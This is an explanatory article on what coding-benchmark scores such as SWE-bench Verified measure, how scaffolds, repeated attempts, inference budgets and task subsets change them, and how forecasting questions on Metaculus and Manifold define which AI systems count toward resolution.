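# Which AI systems count when a forecasting question about a coding benchmark is resolved: scaffolds, repeated attempts, inference budgets and unreleased models

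## What does a score on a coding benchmark measure?

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks whose answers are marked automatically. AI companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and forecasters write questions about these scores, such as whether any AI system will reach 90% on a given benchmark by the end of a given year. A model may well have several scores on the same benchmark, although such questions are worded as if it had only one. The score depends on the software around the model, the number of tries, the computing power available for each task, and the usual practices of whoever ran the test.

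SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 repair tasks from real software projects. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that scores on it rose from 40% to above 80% in one year. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes it as a standard metric in announcements of new models, but advises developers to switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, because tasks from SWE-bench Verified have increasingly appeared in models' training.

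### The tasks and the marking

The tasks began as ordinary bug reports and feature requests. On GitHub, a site where many open-source projects keep their code, a user reports a fault by opening an *issue*. A developer with a fix submits a *pull request*, a proposed change that the project's maintainers may merge into the code. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests with and without each fix, and kept the 2,294 tasks where the code installed and the fix made at least one failing test pass.

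Many of these tasks turned out to be unfair. One could be passed only by producing a warning in an exact wording that appears nowhere in the issue. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 Python developers screened 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task separately, and a task was removed if any of them reported a serious problem. This rule removed 68.3% of the sample. OpenAI then took as many of the longer remaining tasks as it could and chose the rest at random to bring the set to 500.

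Most of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are small. According to Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, the people who screened the tasks estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. They estimated that only three would take more than four hours. About 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, and nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django. A high score is therefore good evidence that a system can make small, clearly described repairs to well-known Python code, but weaker evidence that it can do other kinds of software engineering.

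One of the 500 tasks concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The issue reports that a function named kernS crashes on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)", because the code uses a variable called kern before giving it a value. An AI system receives the text of the issue and the whole codebase as it stood before the fix. It must submit a *patch*, a file listing which lines to change. A correct diagnosis without a working patch scores zero.

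The marking software then rebuilds the old codebase, adds the tests from the human pull request, applies the system's patch and runs the tests. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* has all this happen inside a container, a sealed software environment meant to behave identically on every machine. Two groups of tests mark the answer:

- *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and must start passing. For the SymPy task, the added test checks that kernS now returns 2*x/(x-1) for the reported input.
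- *Pass-to-pass* tests already pass on the old code and must keep passing. They catch a patch that repairs one thing and breaks another.

A score on the original SWE-bench is the percentage of tasks resolved. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, and a patch must pass every test in both groups to resolve the task. Jimenez and colleagues count a test that is missing from the output as a failure. They name some kinds of near miss, such as "Breaking Resolved" for a patch that fixes the reported fault but breaks something else, but a near miss gets no more credit than submitting no patch.

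These tests are hidden in that the system is not allowed to see them while it works, but the dataset is public. Each record in the SWE-bench files includes the human fix alongside the issue text, with a comment telling solvers not to look at it. A patch can also pass the tests without being good enough to use. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four active maintainers review patches that the automatic marker had accepted, and reported that many would not be merged.

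### Six parts of one score

Anthropic points out that a test of an AI agent tests the model and its scaffold together, although people tend to call the resulting percentage the model's score. The scaffold, which many developers call a harness, is the software around a model that prompts it, gives it tools, runs its commands and controls when it stops. A change in the model, the scaffold, the number of attempts, the inference budget, the task set or the marking procedure can change the score, and all six come up in the kernS task.

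The *model* is the trained language model. It reads and produces text, but cannot open a file or run a program by itself. On the kernS issue, a stronger model is more likely to work out which conditions leave the variable without a value, and to write a fix that leaves the rest of the function alone.

Whether it gets the chance depends on the *scaffold*. In the original 2023 experiments, a keyword search picked out some files, and the model wrote its patch from those in one go. In almost half of all tasks, the search missed every file that the human fix had changed when there was room for 27,000 tokens (the short chunks of text that models read and write). If that happened with kernS, the model would have to repair a function whose code it hadn't been given. The SWE-bench team now compares models in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that runs every model in a simple loop with only a command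 line. There the model can search for kernS, reproduce the crash, edit the code and try the input again. The team's full leaderboard also includes elaborate systems that produce several solutions and review them. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's score on a 300-task version of the benchmark ranged from 2.7% to 28.3%, depending on the scaffold.

The score also depends on the *number of attempts*. One system might submit the first patch it finishes, while another writes five and chooses one. Model outputs vary from run to run, so the second system has an advantage even if everything else is equal.

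The *inference budget* is the limit on the tokens, time, computing power or money a model can use on each task. Epoch AI is a research group that runs the benchmark itself. Its method page, *SWE-bench Verified*, sets one limit of 2 million tokens for new reading and writing, and another of 20 million tokens for earlier text that the model rereads from a cache. A model that exceeds either limit must submit its work as it stands. The kernS repair should stay far below both limits, and Epoch AI has seen runs reach them only when something had gone wrong, such as a model getting stuck in a loop. A much smaller budget could end the run while the model was still looking for the function.

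The weight of the kernS task depends on the *task set*. It is worth 0.2 percentage points in a set of 500 tasks, and slightly more if the tester leaves some out. Epoch AI uses 484, because 16 do not run reliably on its machines. It notes that OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Omissions on this scale probably matter little. GPT-5 mini's 59.9% on one leaderboard would become 59.8% without the 16 tasks that Epoch AI omits. Switching to a different set matters much more. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on Verified.

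The last part is the *marking procedure*, which includes the tests and the machine they run on. If SymPy fails to install properly, even a correct kernS patch fails. The procedure can also make a score too high, because a project's version history can contain the human fix, which a model can find and copy. Epoch AI guards against this by deleting all history later than the issue and cutting off network access.

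These parts often change together. On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits at once and reran key models. The same models scored significantly higher, but the published scores do not show how much each upgrade contributed.

### One attempt, several attempts, and a choice among them

Three measures look alike in a table of results but mean different things. The *single-attempt score*, or pass@1, is the share of tasks for which the system's single answer passes the hidden tests. *Pass@k* is the share for which at least one of k answers passes. *Best-of-n with selection* is the share solved when the system produces n answers per task and picks one to submit without seeing the hidden tests. Developers often call this method parallel test-time compute.

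*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that already knows the tests choose the best of k answers. A real system can't see those tests, so its score depends on how well it can choose by other means. With five candidate patches for kernS, it could run the input from the issue and the project's existing tests, and drop any patch that fails. That would work well here, since the hidden test checks the very example in the issue, but badly where the hidden test checks something the issue never mentions.

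Chen and colleagues measured all three on 164 short Python problems, using an early OpenAI coding model called Codex-S. With one answer per problem, the model solved 37.7%. When it wrote 100 answers and submitted the one to which it had assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. When an oracle used the tests themselves to pick from the 100 answers, it solved 77.5%. Selecting by probability therefore captured about a sixth of the oracle's gain over a single answer. Better selectors exist, but none can beat the oracle, because no selector can pick a correct answer from a batch that contains none.

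To measure pass@k, a tester could make exactly k attempts at each task and see whether any succeeds, but the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead make n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count the c that pass, and compute for each task

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

before averaging over all tasks. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that all failed. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random group of k attempts contains no success. Suppose a system makes 10 attempts at a task and 3 pass. For k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 possible groups of five, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them consist of failures only. Pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. For one attempt the same formula gives 0.30.

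If a system solves a task 30% of the time and makes five independent attempts, all five fail with probability 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 0.17, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.83. If a selector then picks a correct answer three times in four when there is one, the system submits a correct answer with probability 0.83 × 0.75, or about 0.62. That is about twice the single-attempt rate, with the same model and no access to the hidden tests.

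The 0.92 and the 0.83 differ because the first is an estimate from one record of ten attempts, while the second takes the 30% as the true rate. Ten attempts at a true rate of 30% will sometimes yield one success, for which the formula gives 0.50, or none, for which it gives zero. Over many sets of ten attempts, the estimate averages 0.83. Chen and colleagues show that putting the measured rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^k instead gives a biased estimate. In this example it would average about 0.76, which is too low.

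Testers often run a whole benchmark several times and report the mean because, as Anthropic explains, results vary between runs and more trials give a steadier figure. Averaging doesn't give the system extra chances to succeed. If it solves a task 30% of the time, its expected score on that task is still 30% when five runs are averaged.

On a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, a system always solves 60, never solves 20, and solves each of the other 20 with probability 0.3. Its single-attempt score and the mean of five runs are both 66% on average. Its pass@5 is about 77%, and with the selector from the example above it scores about 72%. The answer to a forecasting question about whether the system will reach 70% therefore depends on which of these scores counts. The scores would all be the same if the system were perfectly consistent, because extra attempts help only on tasks that it solves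 some of the time.

### How a forecasting question reaches an answer

A forecasting question about a benchmark needs a threshold (say 90%), a deadline, a resolution source (the page, body or person whose figure settles the question) and someone to rule on unclear cases. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, only the administrators can resolve a question, and they go by its written criteria, which the platform compares to a legal contract. Under Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, writers should define their terms, provide for edge cases and plan for a source that stops publishing. If a source fails and the question has no rule for that, the administrators try to find an equivalent. They may clarify a question while it is open, preferably early, since changing its meaning is unfair to people who have already made forecasts. They resolve a question as Ambiguous if the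 facts remain too uncertain, or annul it if the facts are clear but the wording does not cover them. Nobody receives a score in either case. Other forecasting projects rule on their own questions. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) asked survey respondents to predict the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by 31 December 2025. They refused to count a reported 71.7% for OpenAI's o3 model because they understood it to be the best of five attempts.

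## What have forecasting questions said about which systems count?

Few people who write questions about coding benchmarks define which AI systems count. The fullest definition comes from a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains and demonstrates AI. Most other writers name a source for the score and let whoever runs the test choose the scaffold, the number of attempts and the inference budget.

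### The AI Digest survey of 2025

Binksmith and colleagues ran the survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and kept answers from 421 people. People could also bet on the survey's SWE-bench Verified question on Manifold, a prediction-market site that mostly uses play money. The full rule appears in Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st*.

This rule allows any scaffold, as well as tools and other techniques for improving a model's performance at inference time, under two conditions. The system must have no systematic advantage over the humans it is compared with. For example, it may not use the internet if they couldn't, or have several answers marked if they had only one. The computing for a task must also cost no more than a human's wages for doing the same task equally well.

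Pass@k breaks the first condition. An engineer who fixes a GitHub issue at work doesn't have the hidden tests, so a system that uses them to pick its best answer has an unfair advantage. The same survey accepts pass@k on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks from METR, because the human participants could see their scores too, according to Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved*. Anyone who answered both questions therefore had to count repeated attempts in one but not the other. The best RE-Bench score at the end of 2024, 0.61 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came from taking the best of 128 half-hour attempts at each task.

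The last clause covers contamination, where a model was trained on the tasks or their answers. If there is evidence that contamination substantially raised a score, AI Digest can adjust or disqualify the score. The rule doesn't specify how much evidence is enough or how to calculate the adjustment.

The rule is unclear about best-of-n with selection. A system that writes ten patches and submits one without seeing the hidden tests seems to meet both conditions, if it is cheap enough. But Binksmith and colleagues later wrote that they accept only the "best of 1 attempt", which a strict reader could take to exclude such a system. The rule also does not specify whether the public must be able to use the system. Its opening phrase, "realistic deployment constraints", might rule out some unreleased systems, but nothing in the text applies it to them.

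Epoch AI's analysis of the survey gives a median forecast of 88% and a resolved value of 80.9%. The resolved value matches the score that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, which the directory There's An AI For That lists as self-reported. AI Digest therefore seems to have accepted a developer-reported score unchanged. Although the median forecast was too high, 87% of the 146 usable 80% ranges that forecasters gave contained the final score.

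Some of the spread in the forecasts probably came from confusion about which systems counted. Epoch AI gives the score at the time of forecasting as 55.0%, or 71.7% after OpenAI announced o3, although the survey did not count o3's score. In their written reasons, some respondents started from about 72% and others from 55%, the score of Amazon's Q Developer Agent. AI Digest also updated the reference scores several weeks after the survey opened.

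The median forecast would have been almost exactly right if the survey's rule had not excluded oracles, which pick the best answer to each task from many runs. Across all of Epoch AI's own runs, 87% of the tasks had a correct answer from at least one model, so an oracle choosing from those runs would have achieved that score.

Markets with the same rule could still pay out differently. Manifold had a second, cash market on the question, which it settled early when it closed its cash business in February 2025. It assigned 29% of the payout to each of the two bands above 85% and 24% to the 75–85% band, which turned out to be correct.

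### Other questions about SWE-bench

Another Manifold question, *Top SWE-Bench Verified score in 2025?*, relied on official announcements by companies, research labs and universities. A score counted only if it came from "a single model or system (not an ensemble of different approaches)" and from the standard SWE-bench Verified methodology. The question didn't define these terms. The benchmark fixes the tasks and the marking, but testers choose their own scaffolds, so it's hard to say what a non-standard scaffold would be. If one model writes patches and a second model reviews them, the pair could be a single system or an ensemble.

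Traders did not always use the named source either. The rule relies on announcements, but in an earlier copy of the same market on Manifold, one trader used the SWE-bench leaderboard. The trader treated a result below 70% as practically impossible because the leaderboard already listed 73.2% for Claude 4 Opus.

Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* asks when a "fully automated" system will first record an average accuracy of 95%. It sets no limit on computing and has no rule on repeated attempts. "Average" may mean the mean over several runs or the share of tasks solved.

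The evidence for that question must be a peer-reviewed paper on arXiv or an official entry on a public leaderboard. The first option is odd if taken literally, because arXiv hosts papers without peer review. One suggested leaderboard is Princeton University's HAL, but HAL's page covers *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a smaller version of the benchmark.

The question can also be resolved using "another credible source", and one may already have published results that resolve it. Vals AI, a company that tests models itself, found that Claude Opus 5 solved 98% of the tasks that should take an engineer under 15 minutes, 97% of those that should take up to an hour, 90% of those in the one-to-four-hour group, and all three of the longest tasks. The overall average, weighted by the number of tasks in each group, is about 97%. Someone who considers Vals AI credible could resolve the question now, but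 a stricter judge might wait for a paper or an entry on the official leaderboard.

Manifold's *Best Lab on SWE-Bench Verified EOY 2025* asked which company would report the highest score, and used press releases to decide the answer. According to its background notes, the scaffold significantly affects performance, but the rule doesn't restrict scaffolds, attempts or budget. A company could have won by running a slightly weaker model in a much more elaborate system. The market resolved to Anthropic on 31 January 2026.

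A much earlier Manifold question, *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench assistance, by 2025?*, covers only the "assisted" category of the original SWE-bench leaderboard, in which the tester gives the model the correct files to edit. The best score in that category was 4.8% when the question was written. Assisted scores are not comparable with ordinary ones because the model skips the search step, which many early systems failed at. Leaderboards also change their categories, and by May 2026 SWE-bench no longer listed an assisted one.

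The titles of two Metaculus questions from 2024 refer only to "models" reaching a score. The estimate on Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024) was 7 January 2026, from 15 forecasters. The other, Metaculus' *When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench* (2024), has a correction in its title specifying the Verified version, which is a large change because GPT-4o scored about twice as high on Verified as on the original benchmark. The word "models" is still ambiguous. Many leaderboard entries come from firms that build a scaffold around another company's model, and forecasters could reasonably disagree about whether such an entry counts as a model's score.

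Forecasts outside the platforms can be just as vague about which systems count. A list of predictions on Ren's Substack gives an 85% probability that "a frontier AI system" will exceed 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2026. "Frontier" normally means among the most capable, which doesn't specify which scaffolds or how many attempts are allowed.

OpenAI now recommends the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. Manifold's *Top SWE-Bench Pro score by Jan 1, 2027?* will use the top entry on Scale AI's public leaderboard on that date, so the result depends partly on how Scale AI tests models. One trader argued for a low result because OpenAI had reported only small gains between GPT-5.2 and its successors. OpenAI's reports can show how fast the models are improving, but they don't determine how the market resolves.

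### The coding test in Metaculus' general-AI question

One of the best-known forecasting questions about AI also contains a coding benchmark. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) requires a single system to convince judges in a two-hour conversation that it is human, assemble a model car, do well on a broad knowledge exam, and solve programming problems. A Manifold question with the same title mirrors it and gives the full text.

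The coding criterion is "top-1 strict accuracy of at least 90.0%" on the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming problems by Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues. Under strict accuracy, a program must pass every test for its problem. Top-1 accuracy corresponds to the single-attempt score. The text contrasts it with top-k accuracy, where the model generates k outputs and the best one is selected. The text doesn't specify whether the selector can see the tests, so it is unclear whether a system that chooses among its own drafts would qualify.

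The system must also be "unified", rather than a collection of specialised sub-systems. A coding scaffold that has no part in the other three tests might fail this condition, although it would be acceptable in the AI Digest survey. A confident and credible statement by the developers is enough, even if the public has no access to the system. The resolution date is the day a talk, paper or press release first describes the system and its abilities.

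Metaculus opened the question on 23 August 2020, but APPS dates from 2021, so the coding criterion can't be part of the original wording. The text has changed again since the mirror was made. The mirror requires at least 75% in every subject of the knowledge exam and 90% on average, while a March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* requires only the 90% average. The coding criterion in that copy still requires a top-1 result.

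Developers now rarely report scores on APPS, which makes it hard to use for resolving questions. *Forecasting AGI*, a 2025 essay on the Alignment Forum, noted that most of the best models had no APPS result. The latest score it cited was 22% for GPT-4, and it guessed from SWE-bench scores that o3 would get above 50%. It considered robotics the likely obstacle to a resolution, unless APPS contains too many errors for any system to reach 90%. The essay also gave the criterion as 90% on APPS with a single attempt per question, leaving out the restriction to interview-level problems.

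Other Metaculus questions limit the number of attempts in their titles. *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* (2021) requires the system to solve the problems "on its first try". A question opened in 2022 was about the best top-1 accuracy on the introductory APPS problems. It remained unresolved after closing in September 2025, and a precise rule about attempts does little to help resolve a question if nobody publishes the score.

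### The questions for 2026

AI Digest's next survey replaced SWE-bench Verified with another measure of software engineering, METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, in working time for skilled humans, that an AI system completes half the time. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* asks how many months the record horizon takes to double.

The rule on which systems count is mostly the same as in 2025. It still permits any scaffold, rejects pass@k and allows adjustments for contamination. The wage cap now comes with a step-by-step method for estimating human costs. Under a new clause, the resolver may count a model released in 2026 but tested after the year ends if the late test gave it no unfair advantage, for example if its scaffold would have been available in 2026. The rule also names Eli Lifland as the final judge. Lifland wrote in *Forecast how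 AI will progress in 2026* that he had also resolved the 2025 questions, and had therefore committed to staying anonymous on the forecasters' leaderboard.

The common rule varies a little by benchmark. Internet access is its standard example of an unfair advantage, but Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?* explicitly allows browsing. OpenAI reports results on that test, and the question resolves as ambiguous if no 2026 results come out. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 37 benchmarks into one number. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* applies the ban on pass@k to each benchmark separately, so a reader would have to check 37 testing methods to know exactly what the ban covers.

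Metaculus's questions for 2026 include one on the highest scores in a group of AI benchmarks before September and another on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Neither title mentions scaffolds or attempts, but the second question names a single tester. So does a Metaculus contest question that depends entirely on METR's estimate, and Manifold's *Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* follows that question. Naming one tester settles many details, because that tester has already chosen a scaffold and a budget. The forecaster then has to predict those choices as well as the progress of AI.

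### Missing clauses and conflicting answers

The table compares the wording of the main questions. "No rule" means that the resolution criteria do not address the point.

| Question | Scaffold | Attempts | Budget | Public availability | Resolution source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest 2025, on Manifold | Any, without an unfair advantage | Pass@k rejected | No more than human wages | No rule | AI Digest |
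| Top score in 2025, on Manifold | "Standard" method, single model or system | No rule | No rule | Score must be public; no rule on the model | Official announcements |
| Year of 95%, on Manifold | Any "fully automated" system | No rule | Unlimited | No rule | Paper, leaderboard or other credible source |
| Best lab in 2025, on Manifold | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule | Companies' press releases |
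| Assisted category, on Manifold | Model receives the correct files | No rule | No rule | No rule | SWE-bench leaderboard |
| 90% date, on Metaculus | Title has only "models" | Not in title | Not in title | Not in title | Not in title |
| General AI, mirrored on Manifold | One unified system | Top-1 only | No rule | Public description is enough | Demonstration, developers' statement or committee |
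| AI Digest 2026, on Manifold | Any, without an unfair advantage | Pass@k rejected | No more than human cost | Late tests possible for models released in 2026 | METR's data, with Lifland as judge |

Forecasting questions most often omit whether a system must be publicly available. Two markets on METR's time horizon differ on this point. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* counts only models released by 31 August 2026 and allows two more months for testing. Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* counts any AI system that METR measures by the end of the year. If METR measured a record horizon in July for an unreleased model, only the second market would count it.

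None of the SWE-bench Verified rules in the table covers scores on only part of the task set. A trader on the AI Digest market complained that OpenAI reported results on 477 of the 500 tasks. Leaving out tasks usually has a small effect, but it could decide a close question. Epoch AI calculated that leaving out the 16 tasks it excludes could raise a score by up to 3.2 percentage points, if a model failed all 16 and solved the rest.

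Few questions limit the inference budget, but a limit can reverse the answer. On Manifold's *By when will 85% be reached*, a market about ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles, a trader argued in the comments for a NO resolution because o3 had passed 85% only by far exceeding the cost limit.

Suppose a company had announced in December 2025 that an unreleased model scored 91% on SWE-bench Verified. Suppose also that the model had written eight patches per task and picked one without seeing the hidden tests, and that the computing had cost more than an engineer's wages. The company would have won the market on the best lab. Under the AI Digest question's rules, the score would have been excluded on cost alone, leaving the answer at 80.9%. The market on the top score of 2025 would have moved up to its 85–95% band if its administrator considered eight patches per task standard, and stayed in the 70–84%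 band otherwise. The answer to the 90% question on Metaculus would have depended on what "models" means.

The actual scores at the end of 2025 caused fewer problems. A chart of the SWE-bench leaderboard that the programmer Simon Willison discussed shows Claude Opus 4.5 at 76.8% with the minimal scaffold, while AI Digest used the developer's figure of 80.9%. Both figures fall in the same band in the AI Digest market, and the same is true in the market on the top score. But a yes-or-no question with a threshold of 80% would have resolved YES on the developer's figure and NO on the minimal-scaffold figure.

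## Does a custom scaffold count, and how much does it add?

A custom scaffold counts under most forecasting questions, because their rules either allow any scaffold or don't mention scaffolds. When testers changed the scaffold but kept the same model, scores moved by less than one percentage point in some cases and by more than 30 in others. A developer's own scaffold does not always score higher than a simple loop.

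### How a scaffold turns a failure into a pass

A language model reads and writes text, and the scaffold does everything else. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into six jobs: presenting observations to the model, managing its context (the text it can read at one time), running the loop, carrying out actions, storing the state of the work, and verifying results. For *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues built a bare scaffold, an improved one and a full one, and studied the logs to see why the same model failed a task in one and passed it in another.

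Before each step, the scaffold builds the model's context by choosing how much of the issue, the code and the model's earlier work to include. The bare scaffold added every step to a growing history. Models using it often found a plausible fix, but then lost track of important details or ran out of steps. The improved scaffold summarised older steps and brought back the five most relevant ones. Models using it explored less widely and wrote smaller patches, which were less likely to break existing tests.

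The scaffold also *offers tools*. SWE-agent, an early scaffold for these tasks, has a viewer that shows 100 lines of a file at a time and an editor that checks the code for errors. Good tools prevent careless mistakes, but unfamiliar ones can cause failures. A model that understood the kernS bug would still score zero if it couldn't save its edit. When Brand and Denain ran models with SWE-agent's tools in 2025, some models often could not call the tools properly, and those runs failed.

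Commands fail for many reasons unrelated to the bug, so the scaffold must *handle errors*. The bare scaffold passed on the raw error message and never retried. The improved one retried up to three times after a timeout or network fault, waiting longer each time, and reported errors in a consistent format. A brief network fault then delayed the model by a few seconds instead of using up a step.

Some scaffolds check the model's work before submitting it. In the improved scaffold, models sometimes treated a test command that had run no tests as evidence of success, or accepted a patch that fixed the reported fault but broke something else. The full scaffold flagged these mistakes in time to correct them. It didn't need the hidden tests, because a project's existing tests and a record of failed edits are often enough to catch such mistakes.

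Finally, the scaffold *determines when to stop*. A model may submit too early, or repeat a failed action until its budget runs out. The full scaffold checked for repeated actions and could return to an earlier saved state. Epoch AI's scaffold shows the model how many tokens it has left after every turn.

A scaffold can also make a model fail a task it would otherwise pass. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a task that limited how often the system could query a function. In several runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code used most of its queries through an automated script without printing the results.

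### The best-known gaps and their sources

Three comparisons come up repeatedly in arguments about scaffolds, and they are not equally well supported.

In December 2025, Epoch AI wrote that switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, by up to 15. Epoch AI is the original source for both figures, but it didn't give the underlying scores or name the scaffolds. For details it pointed to Brand and Denain's review, which dates from June 2025, before either model came out. Both figures are maximums, so a typical change of scaffold would presumably make less difference.

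The evidence for Grok 4, a model from xAI, is weaker. Zhang and colleagues list it at 58.6% in SWE-agent and at 72–75% in xAI's own scaffold. The lower figure is plausible, since Vals AI lists Grok 4 at 57.8% in mini-SWE-agent. For the higher figure, they cite Vals AI, which could only have passed on a number from xAI, and an Anthropic article about Claude 3.5 Sonnet from January 2025, months before Grok 4 existed. The gap between the two scaffolds therefore depends on a score that xAI reported and whose method is unknown.

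The gap between scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro looks too large. Scale AI, which created the benchmark, measured 45.9% in SWE-agent. Zhang and colleagues took the higher figure, 55.4% in Claude Code, from *SWE-bench Pro* (2026), a frequently updated page by Morph, which sells tools for coding agents. The page still lists Scale AI's 45.9% but no longer lists 55.4% for this model.

Other testers found a smaller difference. Augment Code's *Auggie tops SWE-bench Pro* puts Claude Opus 4.5 at 49.75% in Claude Code, 50.21% in the coding product Cursor and 51.80% in its own product, Auggie. Augment Code had a commercial reason to make Auggie look best, but *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports a similar score of 51.4% in Terminus-2, a much simpler scaffold that offers the model only a command line. It lists Anthropic's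 own figure as 51.6%. About four to six of the original 9.5 points therefore seem well supported, and a model can gain them without a custom product.

Zhang and colleagues cite much larger gaps from Princeton's HAL. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of SWE-bench Verified Mini in SWE-agent but only 34% in HAL's general-purpose scaffold, and GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12%. These results are good evidence that an unsuitable scaffold can greatly lower a score, but poor evidence of how much a custom scaffold improves on a suitable one.

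### Minimal scaffolds against developers' own products

In a minimal scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent, the model has to search, edit and test with ordinary commands, and the scaffold does not check the patch. Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding products, add their own instructions and tools. Developers can also tune a model to work well in their own product, so it would probably score higher there.

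Three groups have compared the two kinds of scaffold directly. CAIS ran the models on SWE-bench Pro, and Vals AI ran them on SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026) used 53 tasks from SGLang, a program for running language models on servers.

| Benchmark | Model | Command-line scaffold | Developer's product | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% (Codex) | +4.2 |
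| SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% (Codex) | +12.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% (Codex) | +14.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 76.4% (Codex) | −6.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 85.8% (Claude Code) | −2.8 |
| SWE-Serve | GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.5% | 73.6% (Codex) | −1.9 |
| SWE-Serve | Claude Opus 5 | 75.5% | 69.8% (Claude Code) | −5.7 |

The developer's product helped all three GPT-5.4 models, and the two smaller ones gained the most. This fits Epoch AI's view that scaffolds matter most for weaker models, although CAIS also found a 25-point gap for the full-sized GPT-5. For the four newer models, the command line did slightly better.

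Some of those reversals may be chance. Williams and colleagues ran each SWE-Serve task three times, for 159 attempts per scaffold. Codex had three fewer successes than mini-SWE-agent, and Claude Code had nine fewer. But DeepSWE's developers also found no advantage for the companies' own scaffolds on their benchmark.

The products may also have stopped sooner. In Vals AI's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 spent an average of 2 minutes 15 seconds and $0.67 per task in Claude Code, compared with 9 minutes 27 seconds and $1.92 in mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.5 was also faster and cheaper in Codex. A company that sells a coding tool has good reason to save its customers time and money, even if this lowers its benchmark score by a few points. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of the scaffold and the inference budget.

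Scores also differ between minimal scaffolds. Morph's copy of Scale AI's leaderboard lists GPT-5.4 at 59.1% in mini-SWE-agent, almost nine points above CAIS's result in Terminus-2 and above the 57.7% that OpenAI reported. The scaffold may not be the only cause. CAIS blocked access to the project history, where a model can find the human fix, and Scale AI has not published which version of mini-SWE-agent it used. A question that requires "a minimal scaffold" without naming one could still have two very different answers.

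### Why Epoch AI's scores rose in February 2026

Brand and Denain report that some models couldn't call the SWE-agent tools used in Epoch AI's earlier runs. This probably explains part of the rise in Epoch AI's scores after its upgrade. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 33% in the earlier runs, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% using a different scaffold, Agentless.

The new scaffold is still a simple loop, but it has more familiar tools: a command line, a file editor like Anthropic's and a patch tool like OpenAI's. Epoch AI chose them because many other developers use them and they have changed little over several generations of models. Most models have probably been trained with similar tools, so fewer runs should fail for reasons unrelated to programming. The changes to the test environments and token limits may also account for some of the rise.

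The day after the upgrade, Epoch AI also added support for Claude Code and Codex. The answer to a forecasting question that resolves on Epoch AI's highest score therefore depends on whether results from those products count and which version of the simple loop applies. Such a question could have moved towards YES in February without a new model release.

### Do scaffolds explain more of the variation than models?

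Zhang and colleagues claim that they often do, if the tasks take many steps and the models are about equally strong. They argue that a better model makes fewer mistakes, but the scaffold determines how soon the model detects a mistake and whether it can recover. They tested this by running three models in their three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each.

They then compared two kinds of variance. *Scaffold variance* is how much one model's score varies across the scaffolds, and *model variance* is how much the scores in one scaffold vary across the models. GLM-5.1, for example, scored 52.5%, 56.5% and 65.5% in the three scaffolds. Its mean is 58.2%, and its scaffold variance, the average squared distance from that mean, is 29.6. Scaffold variance averaged 18.5 over the three models, while model variance averaged 2.4 over the three scaffolds, a ratio of 7.8 to 1.

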